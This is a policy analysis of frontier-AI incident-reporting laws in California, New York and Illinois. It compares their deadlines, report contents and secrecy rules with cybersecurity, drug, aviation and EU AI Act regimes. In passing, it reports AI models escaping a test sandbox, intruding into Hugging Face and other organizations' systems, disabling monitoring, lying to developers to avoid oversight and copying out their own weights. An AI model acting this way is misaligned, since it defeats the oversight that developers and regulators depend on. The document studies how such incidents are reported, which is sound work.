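Under the enacted provisions, a developer "may" amend its incident report. The reporting sections do not expressly require it to correct a first report that it learns was wrong, and they set no deadline for amendments. New York's new office could change this through its power to require further information after an incident. Elsewhere, officials may have to ask for updates and rely on companies to provide them voluntarily.

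Honest mistakes carry limited legal risk. The three laws forbid certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A first report that clearly separates what the developer knows from what it suspects should fit easily within that exemption.

### Speed against accuracy

An early report gives officials more time to act, but it is more likely to be wrong. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that companies may struggle to meet New York's 72-hour limit because an incident is usually followed by "lots of chaos" over how and why it happened. The people who best understand the failure may also be the ones trying to stop it, and helping lawyers with a report takes them away from that work.

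False alarms also burden the government. If the valve turns out to have caused the burn, officials in two states will have spent time on an ordinary workplace accident. With a 15-day limit, the developer could have learned the cause before the deadline and not filed a report.

Arnold and Llerena propose two-stage reporting for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident. The law could require a simple notice at first, then a thorough report after the company has resolved the problem or when officials ask for one. They think only a small number of severe incidents need a rapid response from law enforcement and others, and that many events could have more relaxed deadlines. They would give the intrusion into Hugging Face a more relaxed deadline, though they want the law to cover events like it.

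New York and Illinois already have most of the first stage, since a few sentences can satisfy the 72-hour requirement. This weakens the objection about accuracy, because a developer can say in the report that it does not know the cause. Neither state requires a second stage, however, so officials could receive a hurried account on the third day and never get a better one.

California's longer period is defensible for incidents that are over, since Cal OES will mostly use those reports to look for patterns, and well-investigated reports are more useful for that. It is harder to defend for an incident that is still unfolding but does not yet pose an imminent risk of serious injury. The term "discovering" is also vague, and a clearly stated deadline of 15 days from reasonable belief would allow reports to be just as accurate.

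Even the reasonable-belief rule gives developers some incentive to wait. They must report critical safety incidents, and reasonable belief only determines when the report is due. A developer that stayed silent on March 6 and then proved on March 10 that the valve was to blame could argue that no incident had occurred, so it had broken no rule. If the investigation confirmed the incident, the report would already be four days late, and a large developer could face a civil penalty in both New York and Illinois.

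## What does a report contain, and who may see it?

In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, SB 53 requires only four items on the report form: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

New York's form must cover the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management guidance whose article closely follows the statute. Illinois's form must cover them too, but in the Illinois General Assembly's text, the sentence on what developers must disclose lists only the first three. A developer there could argue that it need not provide the fourth, though few would want to make that argument to the Attorney General.

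The second item is the hardest to write because it is a legal argument. To report a deception, for example, a company must explain why its model's behavior demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The list omits much that an official would want to know, including which model was involved, how many people were hurt, whether the danger has passed, what the company has done about it, and whether other developers' models might fail in the same way. Most companies would probably put some of this in the description, but a one-sentence account of the burned hand in the laboratory example would satisfy the third item. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, includes getting sufficient information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

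Members of the public can use the same form, so a hospital or a hacked company could file a report. However, it would rarely know whether the developer had been using the model internally.

Cal OES runs California's online reporting form through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a state unit that shares information about cyber threats, and promises confidentiality to both companies and members of the public. The portal also accepts periodic summaries of risks from internal use. In August 2026, more than seven months after the reporting duty took effect, Cal OES deputy director Jonathan Snow told legislators that the center was still establishing standard procedures for responding to reports, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

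### Who receives the report

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have both received the reports and enforced the bill, so a company would have described its failure to the office that could sue it.

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives the reports and the Attorney General brings any case for penalties. Cal OES can forward a report to the Attorney General but does not have to, so the Attorney General may not know that a late report exists.

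In New York, reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which must consider forwarding them to the state's Attorney General where appropriate. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every report directly and must review it.

Each state also lets the recipient pass reports on to other parts of government.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may get a copy | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
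| Weighing trade secrets and security first | Required | Optional | Required |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes, including copies passed on | Yes |
| First annual summary | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

In California and Illinois, officials must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security before they forward a report. New York's office may consider the same risks, but the statute also lists reasons to share a report, such as the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies.

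The difference could matter for local government. If a frontier model damaged a city's water system, New York's office could give the city the developer's report. The California and Illinois lists do not include cities or counties, though Cal OES could presumably still warn a city of the danger in its own words. "State agencies" probably means each state's own, so Cal OES likely could not send a report to its counterpart in New York.

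No state's list includes other AI developers. Nor do the reporting sections require a company to tell the people its model has harmed.

### What a public-records exemption covers

A state agency must normally give a document to anyone who asks for it, unless an exemption applies. All three enacted laws exempt incident reports as a class. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says California's exemption is meant to protect trade secrets and public safety, but officials do not have to show that a particular report would endanger either. A journalist who asked for the report on the laboratory burn would not get it, even if it contained only three harmless sentences.

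The exemption has gaps, however. It covers only reports that developers submit to the designated office, so an urgent 24-hour notice to a police department would have only the protection that the law gives police records in general. It also covers only reports of critical safety incidents, and a near miss does not meet that definition. A company that volunteers an account of a near miss may therefore have a weaker guarantee of secrecy than one that files a compulsory report. This is odd, because near misses are the events that officials are least likely to hear about in any other way.

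A public-records exemption also does not stop the developer from publishing the report or the state from using it against the developer. None of the three reporting sections offers immunity to a company that reports promptly.

SB 1047, by contrast, expressly exempted safety protocols and auditors' reports from the California Public Records Act, but not incident reports. A court might have taken the omission as deliberate, since the legislators had written an exemption for the other documents.

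Many of the reports would probably still have stayed private. The Public Records Act has a general exemption for the investigative files of the Attorney General's office, which would have received the reports. Another provision lets any agency withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. But the vetoed bill was more open on this point than the law that replaced it, because the Attorney General would have had to justify each use of these exemptions, and a report that led to no investigation might well have become public.

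### Summaries of risk from internal use

The Cal OES portal also accepts summaries of risk assessments, which are easy to confuse with incident reports. Under all three laws, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. For example, if a company has a model write code for its research systems and examines whether the model could disable the monitoring there, it must send the state a summary of the result even if nothing has gone wrong.

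These summaries are due every three months unless the developer has a different reasonable schedule. In California, the developer can set that schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to it. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not have to send summaries.

The word "any" limits the duty, because a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. Each law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they assess this risk, which makes it harder to skip an assessment. Illinois's framework requirement begins in 2028, a year after its duty to send summaries.

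Like incident reports, internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the laws also restrict who in government may see them. California and Illinois officials must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's wording is slightly looser, requiring "reasonable" precautions rather than the "all necessary" ones required by the other two states.

This restriction applies to "any reports related to internal use", which seems broad enough to include some incident reports. If so, a "yes" on the fourth item of the form signals to officials that the stricter rule applies. The text does not specify how that rule fits with the power to forward incident reports to the legislature or the federal government.

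The states differ more on who else may receive the summaries. New York's office may forward them to other governmental entities. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois cover incident reports but do not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether officials there may forward them. California's annual report covers only incidents, so even legislators may never learn what the summaries contain. New York's and Illinois's annual reports can include any other information that officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models.

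Snow told the hearing that the summaries would help the state's cybersecurity center identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. The summaries may be more useful than the incident reports because they are due every few months and do not depend on someone being hurt.

### How many reports have there been?

Nobody outside the government and the companies appears to know whether the portal has received any reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether it had. He gave no number, but said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents they had made public, and that OpenAI's had not met SB 53's threshold. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

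Snow's answer does not show that the number was zero. It is hard to see why he could not have given a figure, since the exemption covers the reports themselves and a count would reveal very little. There is no public figure for internal-use summaries either, although large developers should have been sending them throughout 2026. New York and Illinois have nothing to count yet.

California's first official figures are due on January 1, 2027, when Cal OES must summarize the incidents it has reviewed. The state's register of required reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the Legislature as the recipient and shows nothing filed so far. The statute also requires a copy for the governor. Outsiders will probably be able to read the summary, since KPMG describes the annual reports in all three states as public and the register has a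 space for a link to each report.

Readers may not learn much from the incident information that California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) publishes. Officials must anonymize and aggregate it, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Aggregation works well when there are hundreds of incidents at dozens of companies, but KPMG notes that only a few companies and models may currently meet the laws' revenue and computing thresholds. If Cal OES reviewed a single incident in a year, almost any detail could identify the developer, and a cautious official might report only that one incident had occurred.

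### Substituting a federal rule

In California and New York, replacing the state duty with a federal one would work like this:

1. The state agency adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer tells the agency that it intends to comply by following the federal rule.
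3. The developer then counts as complying with the state duty to the extent that it follows the federal one. If it breaks the federal rule, it has also violated the state law.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the agency revokes the designation, which the agency must do if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

Because a guidance document is enough, a state could make voluntary federal advice enforceable against any developer that chose this route.

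California and New York might not be able to designate the same federal rule. A ten-day federal deadline, for example, would be stricter than California's 15 days but hard to call equivalent to New York's 72 hours.

New York would still get copies of the federal reports, at the same time as the federal government, but California's law does not require the federal rule to provide for any report to the state. Cal OES could therefore designate a federal rule and no longer receive reports from any developer that relied on it, and its annual summaries would cover fewer reports. Public access to the federal government's copies would depend on federal records law.

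No state appears to have designated a federal rule, and there is no obvious candidate. Snow told the August hearing that the federal government had yet to provide a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk. In a November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom accused the federal government of failing to create "any form of meaningful AI oversight". The release also proposed expanding incident reporting in the state. Under Illinois's law, the agency "shall" designate one or more federal rules, whereas the other two states only permit designation. Presumably the Illinois agency can wait until a suitable rule exists.

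The clause may also have been meant to make the state laws easier to defend if the federal government tries to displace them. KPMG considers it unclear whether the option would reduce that risk.

### Should the reports be secret?

Security is the better of the two main arguments for secrecy. A useful incident report explains how a model got around a safeguard or how an intruder reached its weights, and anyone who reads it before the company fixes the problem could use the same method. Publishing a report within days could make a second incident more likely.

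The other argument for secrecy is that it should make companies more willing to include awkward details and early guesses. If a company's lawyers expect reporters and competitors to read a report, they will cut it to the legal minimum, which in this case is very short. I expect the effect of secrecy to be modest, though, because companies often fear the Attorney General more than any other reader, and the exemptions do not keep reports from that office.

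The case against secrecy is that if a developer never files a report, or Cal OES receives one and does nothing, the public has little chance of finding out. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, telling Cal OES about an incident is different from telling the public, and California does make hacked companies disclose data breaches.

Secrecy can also keep a warning from other developers. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its test logs. The review found three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, but OpenAI's disclosure connected it to a developer's internal testing. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES,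 Anthropic might have had no reason to look, and the anonymized annual summary would have arrived months later. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

A weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company decides how much to reveal. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the intrusion, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

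The security argument justifies delaying disclosure much better than it justifies permanent secrecy. A description of a flaw is far less useful to an attacker once developers have fixed it, yet none of the three exemptions expires.

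## How do these deadlines compare with older reporting rules and with Europe's?

Cybersecurity law used a 72-hour deadline years before any state applied one to AI, and drug regulators have long used 15 days. Officials who learn of a cyberattack may be able to warn the next target within a day. Drug regulators usually need many similar reports of patients falling ill after taking a drug before anyone can tell whether the drug was responsible.

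### Cyberattacks and data breaches

The federal rule closest in wording to New York's and Illinois's comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022. Under 6 U.S.C. § 681b, an organization that runs critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which receives the reports, may not shorten the 72-hour deadline.

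No private company has had to meet these deadlines yet, because they apply only once a final rule takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on November 10 that the rule had been under White House review since October 1. CISA had already missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The AI duties in New York and Illinois, which start on January 1, 2027, could therefore take effect before the older federal duty they resemble.

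CIRCIA requires much more detail than the state AI laws. A report must describe the affected systems, the effect on operations, the weaknesses the attacker used and the defenses that were in place, along with anything known about who was responsible. The organization has to give these details only if they are "applicable and available", so it can still file an incomplete report on the third day. It must send updates promptly whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. The state laws permit developers to amend their reports but don't require them to.

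The federal statute also sets deadlines for the government. CISA must immediately check whether a reported incident is part of a continuing threat, quickly circulate anonymized warnings where they would help, and pass the report to other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report but set no comparable deadline for the officials who receive the reports.

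Companies that report under CIRCIA get more protection too. Their reports are exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, as they are under the state AI laws. Under section 681e of the U.S. Code, governments also generally may not use information they obtained solely from a report to take enforcement action against the organization that filed it. Courts may not admit the report, or drafts of it, as evidence. An organization that does not report and receives a subpoena loses some of this protection, because CISA can pass what it learns from the subpoena to regulators or prosecutors. This gives companies a legal incentive to report before officials ask, and none of the state AI laws offers a similar one.

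Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, requires a company to report a breach of personal data to a data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company can supply the details in phases, and it need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave public companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after determining that it was material, meaning important to investors. To stop companies from putting off that determination, the SEC requires them to make it without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. California's SB 53 has no such safeguard if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. Disclosures under the SEC rule are also public, because they are meant to inform investors.

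The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, requires reporting in stages. According to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of a severe security incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available. This staged reporting resembles the two-stage reporting that Arnold and Llerena propose for AI.

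### Medicine and aviation

Drug regulators vary the deadline with the severity of the harm. *Automated Compliance Monitoring based on reporting timelines*, a European Medicines Agency presentation, gives limits of 7, 15 and 90 days for different reports of suspected side effects. The 7-day limit applies when a reaction was fatal or life-threatening and there is a reasonable possibility, even if unproven, that the drug caused it.

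Swiss rules on blood transfusions work similarly. Swissmedic's *Reporting timelines* requires hospitals and others to report deaths and clusters of events immediately, by telephone if necessary, and within 15 days at most. Serious reactions also have a 15-day maximum, and most other events have 60 days. Swissmedic tells people to report as early as possible, even if they are still waiting for test results. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days, but it does not instruct them to file sooner.

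US reporting deadlines for medical devices depend more on what the manufacturer must do next. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. It may therefore have less time to report a dangerous fault it can still correct than a death that has already happened.

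Aviation has almost entirely separate reporting systems for accidents and near misses. After an accident, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately and file a written report within ten days. Near misses go mostly to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary program that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names. The FAA agrees not to penalize an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

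NASA is a useful intermediary because it neither licenses nor punishes pilots. Cal OES does not enforce SB 53 either, but it can forward a developer's report, with the company's name on it, to the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act contains the nearest foreign equivalent to the state duties. Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The Act could therefore cover a model trained with half the computation needed to fall under New York's law.

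The Act itself gives no number of days for these models. The specific deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not a signatory. A company that has not signed must still report without undue delay, but it can argue about what that means in a particular case.

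The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, sets four deadlines for the first report:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

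Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company only has to suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which its reporting section does not define.

A company gets twice as long to report a death as to report a theft, most likely because officials can do more about the theft. A thief may not have used the stolen weights yet, and a damaged power grid may need outside help within hours, while reporting a death mostly helps prevent another one later. That reasoning is weaker if the model is still endangering other people, and the code has no separate deadline for imminent danger like the 24-hour one in the state laws.

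The first report must identify the model, the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. It must also include the available evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can leave an item open if it records that the information is missing. It does not yet have to analyze the root cause or describe related patterns, such as earlier near misses.

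Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an interim report at least every four weeks with anything new it has learned. It must send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as "resolved" once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risk.

Suppose a company learns on March 1, 2027 that someone has copied its model's weights. Its first report is due by March 6. If it files that day, interim reports are due by April 3 and May 1. If it resolves the incident on May 10, the final report is due by July 9. Under the three state laws, the theft alone would not require a report.

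The hypothetical $600 million attack on a power company would also be urgent under the code, with a two-day deadline if the damage to the grid was serious and irreversible. The disabled monitoring program and the failed biological-weapons filter would probably not need their own reports, because under the code, companies are expected to mention near misses only when they seem connected to an actual incident. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

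The Act may not require a company to report the theft, however. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict, so a company could argue that the Act does not require it to report a break-in that causes no further harm, even though the code sets a five-day deadline for doing so. This would be awkward to argue for a company that had signed the code, and an official could reply that stolen weights or compromised computers are themselves serious harm to property.

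Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. Under the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this to the GDPR, under which reporting does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

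The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, but their scope is in dispute. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI filed. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company did not file a report for another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident anyway and was in contact with OpenAI.

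By mid-October the AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats as the first test of the office's powers. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If they are right, this would leave a large gap, because the code expects companies to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release.

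Article 73 imposes a separate duty on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical care. These providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. The general limit is 15 days. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) expressly excludes general-purpose models. Both duties could apply to a single event if a hospital supplier builds a high-risk system on another company's model. The supplier would report to a national authority and the model's developer to the AI Office, whereas the US state laws require a report only from the developer.

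| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | Follow-up | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident occurred | 72 hours | Prompt updates until resolved | Exempt from public-records laws; limits on use in enforcement and in court |
| GDPR | Awareness of a personal-data breach | 72 hours | Details in phases | Officials owe professional secrecy; people at high risk must be told |
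| SEC cyber rule (2023) | Determination that an incident is material | Four business days | Amendment when missing details become available | Public |
| US medical-device reports | Awareness that a device may have caused death or serious injury | 30 days; five working days if urgent action is needed | Supplement within 30 days of new information | Mostly public, without patients' names or trade secrets |
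| US aviation accidents | The accident | Immediately | Written report within ten days | Investigators publish their findings |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary | Ten days to qualify for relief from penalties | NASA may contact the reporter before removing names | Public only after NASA removes identifying details |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Awareness that the model was involved | Two, five, ten or 15 days | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information |

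### Which purpose does each state law fit?

The older rules suggest that a deadline of hours or a few days is most useful when the recipient can still do something about the event. Longer deadlines suit officials who are looking for patterns. Early reports usually contain less, but CIRCIA and the EU code show that a detailed form can have a short deadline if the company may leave gaps and must fill them later.

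New York and Illinois chose a deadline and a reasonable-belief trigger that suit emergency response. But most of the incidents on their list become reportable only after harm has occurred, so a fast report helps mainly when the same model is about to cause more harm. Once an incident is over, officials would learn more from a fuller follow-up report, which neither state requires.

California's 15-day deadline is better suited to learning from incidents than to responding to emergencies. Drug regulators, however, learn from detailed forms and a large number of cases. SB 53 requires only a brief report, as an emergency system would, and does not provide a large number of cases.

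The 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger clearly serves emergency response in all three states. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline also suited its purpose fairly well, because a report of stolen weights could have reached officials while the thief was still deciding what to do with them.

New York and Illinois require deaths to be reported within three days, compared with ten in Europe. Europe's rules cover a wider range of events and are stronger on what happens after the first report.

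### Do deadlines and secrecy improve reporting?

CISA says that organizations can help the victim and warn others by sharing information quickly. This is a good reason for speed, but the effect of a deadline is harder to measure. CISA's explanation doesn't show how often a report on the third day prevents an attack that a report on the tenth would not have.

CIRCIA may eventually provide better evidence. Once the rule is in force, CISA must brief congressional leaders every month on how many reports it received, with separate counts for required and voluntary ones. Those figures could be compared with figures from the voluntary period before the mandate. A rise would be hard to interpret because it could mean that companies were reporting a larger share of attacks or that there were more attacks. The counts also wouldn't measure the quality of the reports.

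The European Medicines Agency already produces automatic lists of drug reports that arrive late. These lists measure how punctually companies file reports, but they omit cases that companies never report and cannot show whether a different deadline would have produced fuller reports.

A published count of frontier AI incidents would be even harder to learn from, because a policy change at one company could double it. Drug regulators, by contrast, can compare thousands of cases from many manufacturers.

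Confidentiality may not work as well for AI reports either. The aviation system protects individuals who fear losing their licenses, while the state AI laws require reports from companies, whose lawyers will weigh lawsuits, investors and reputation. Pilots' experience may be a better guide to what an AI company's engineers would disclose than to what the company would. CIRCIA's protections are designed mainly for victims of an attack. An AI developer whose weights were stolen is a victim, but one whose own model injured someone is not, and the case for keeping its report out of court is much weaker.

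Even checking whether developers report on time will be hard under the state laws, because none of them requires the official form to record when the developer learned of the incident.

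## What did companies object to?

Anthropic thought SB 1047's 72-hour deadline was too short. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called the reporting clauses of both California bills vague or inflexible. Many of the best-known letters against the bills were about issues other than incident reporting.

### Opposing a bill without opposing reporting

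In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition told legislators that SB 1047 was "fundamentally flawed" and that no amount of fine-tuning could fix it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Meta executive Rob Sherman objected to a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). None of these objections was about reporting incidents to the government.

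OpenAI's opposition may have been even more general. In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said that the company's letter did not criticize any provision of his bill. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the letter did not object to the 72-hour rule.

In its June analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) printed opposition arguments from CalChamber's coalition and from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association. These arguments cover liability, criminal penalties, consistency with federal rules and competition between model developers, but not incident reporting.

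A company's opposition to SB 1047 is poor evidence of what it thought about incident reporting. Anthropic, for example, declined to support the bill as it stood in July 2024 but listed a change to the reporting deadline among the "minor changes" it wanted.

### Is 72 hours too short?

In a July 23, 2024 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to extend the deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. It wrote that, in its experience deploying models, such a short deadline was "more likely to distract people trying to respond to a potential incident" than to help.

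The letter gave no example of this happening and no estimate of how long a report would take. But the worry was reasonable given the June 2024 draft of the bill, which left the manner of reporting to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A company could not know whether it would have to submit a paragraph or a long technical account. It would also have had to decide within the 72 hours whether an event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

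Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's other proposals but kept the 72-hour deadline. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill still had "overly short notice periods for incident reporting". It listed this under "miscellaneous other issues", together with identity checks on cloud-computing customers and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. Anthropic thought the burdens of these provisions were likely to be manageable if officials implemented them judiciously, and that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It evidently did not regard the deadline as a reason for a veto.

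Another request in the July letter could have weakened the reporting duty more than the 12 extra days would have. Anthropic wanted the state to take enforcement action before any harm occurred only if a company failed to develop, publish or implement a safety protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The list did not include failing to report an incident. Read literally, the proposal would have let a company ignore the 15-day deadline after a near miss without penalty, unless its own protocol promised a report. Anthropic may not have intended this, since the letter was mainly about stopping the state from dictating what a safety protocol should contain.

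SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report incidents, the period Anthropic had requested, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025. By then the bill also had a 24-hour limit for imminent danger, much shorter than the deadline Anthropic had called a distraction. The company was evidently willing to accept a very short deadline when lives were at stake.

New York and Illinois kept the 72-hour deadline, but their laws require so little in a first report that Anthropic's objection is now much weaker there. The objection is stronger when nobody yet knows whether an event qualifies as a reportable incident, because the company may have to interrupt the investigators to find out whether the 72 hours have already started.

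### Is 15 days too rigid?

CalChamber's coalition thought even 15 days could be too short. Its July 12, 2025 letter addressed SB 53 as amended on July 8, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed its arguments a few days later. The coalition wanted a flexible timeline because "all facts may not be known within 15 days of discovery". It did not propose a longer limit or describe how an extension would work.

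The July text had no provision for correcting or adding to a report. The September 5 version let a developer file an amended report after learning more. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a network of technology companies, nevertheless repeated the July complaint almost word for word in a letter about the September text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, but this letter referred to the September 5 amendments by date.

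The amendment clause addresses most of the complaint. A developer with too few facts to tell whether an incident happened can argue that it has not yet discovered one. An open-ended extension for investigation would have made the deadline very hard to enforce, since the developer controls how long its investigation takes.

The coalition had a better case on penalties. It asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, and for enforcement to concentrate on material failures. In July, Wiener agreed to committee amendments that met part of this request:

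- For an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, the maximum penalty would have been $10,000.
- On a first violation of this kind, the developer would have had 30 days after notice from the Attorney General to put it right.
- A developer that had missed a deadline could do so simply by submitting the late document.

Under that scheme, a company that innocently filed its report on day 20, after the danger had passed, would probably have paid nothing. The grace period would not have covered a company that knowingly failed to report. If that failure created a material risk of death, the company could have owed up to $1 million for a first violation and $10 million for later ones.

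By September, legislators had replaced the tiers and the grace period with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, and the penalty now depended on severity. The coalition complained that this imposed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". That overstates the penalty, because $1 million is the maximum and a harmless late filing should attract far less. But the July version guaranteed leniency for honest mistakes, whereas the final version leaves leniency to the Attorney General and the courts. For the reporting duty, the change was probably worse for both sides, because careful companies lost their grace period and the maximum penalty for the worst offenders fell.

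### Vague triggers

CalChamber (2024) complained in April that SB 1047's incident-reporting requirements were unreasonable and vague, and that they would deter open-source development. At the time, the bill required a report without unreasonable delay and within 72 hours, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). The committee conceded that some of the bill's language was "arguably overly vague", but it was discussing the safety obligations, not the reporting clause.

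The coalition returned to the subject in 2025 and asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" from SB 53. The Chamber of Progress made a related complaint about "catastrophic risk", a term that part of the incident definition relies on. It argued that the definition of the term lacked objective thresholds and left room for subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators. That definition did have numerical thresholds, of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The group's letter is less persuasive because it also attacked a $100 million computing-cost test that the July 8 text did not contain.

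The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that SB 53 covered "a tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". In July 2025 that was only partly true. A contractor who opened a file of model weights without permission would have caused a reportable incident, even if they copied nothing. So would a model that lied to its developer to avoid monitoring, even during routine work. The duty also covered a large developer's older and smaller foundation models. A cautious company might have filed many unnecessary reports to avoid a dispute with the Attorney General.

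Legislators then cut the definition back:

| | SB 53 on July 8, 2025 | SB 53 on September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any foundation model of a covered developer | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Unauthorized access to weights | Any | Only if death or bodily injury results |
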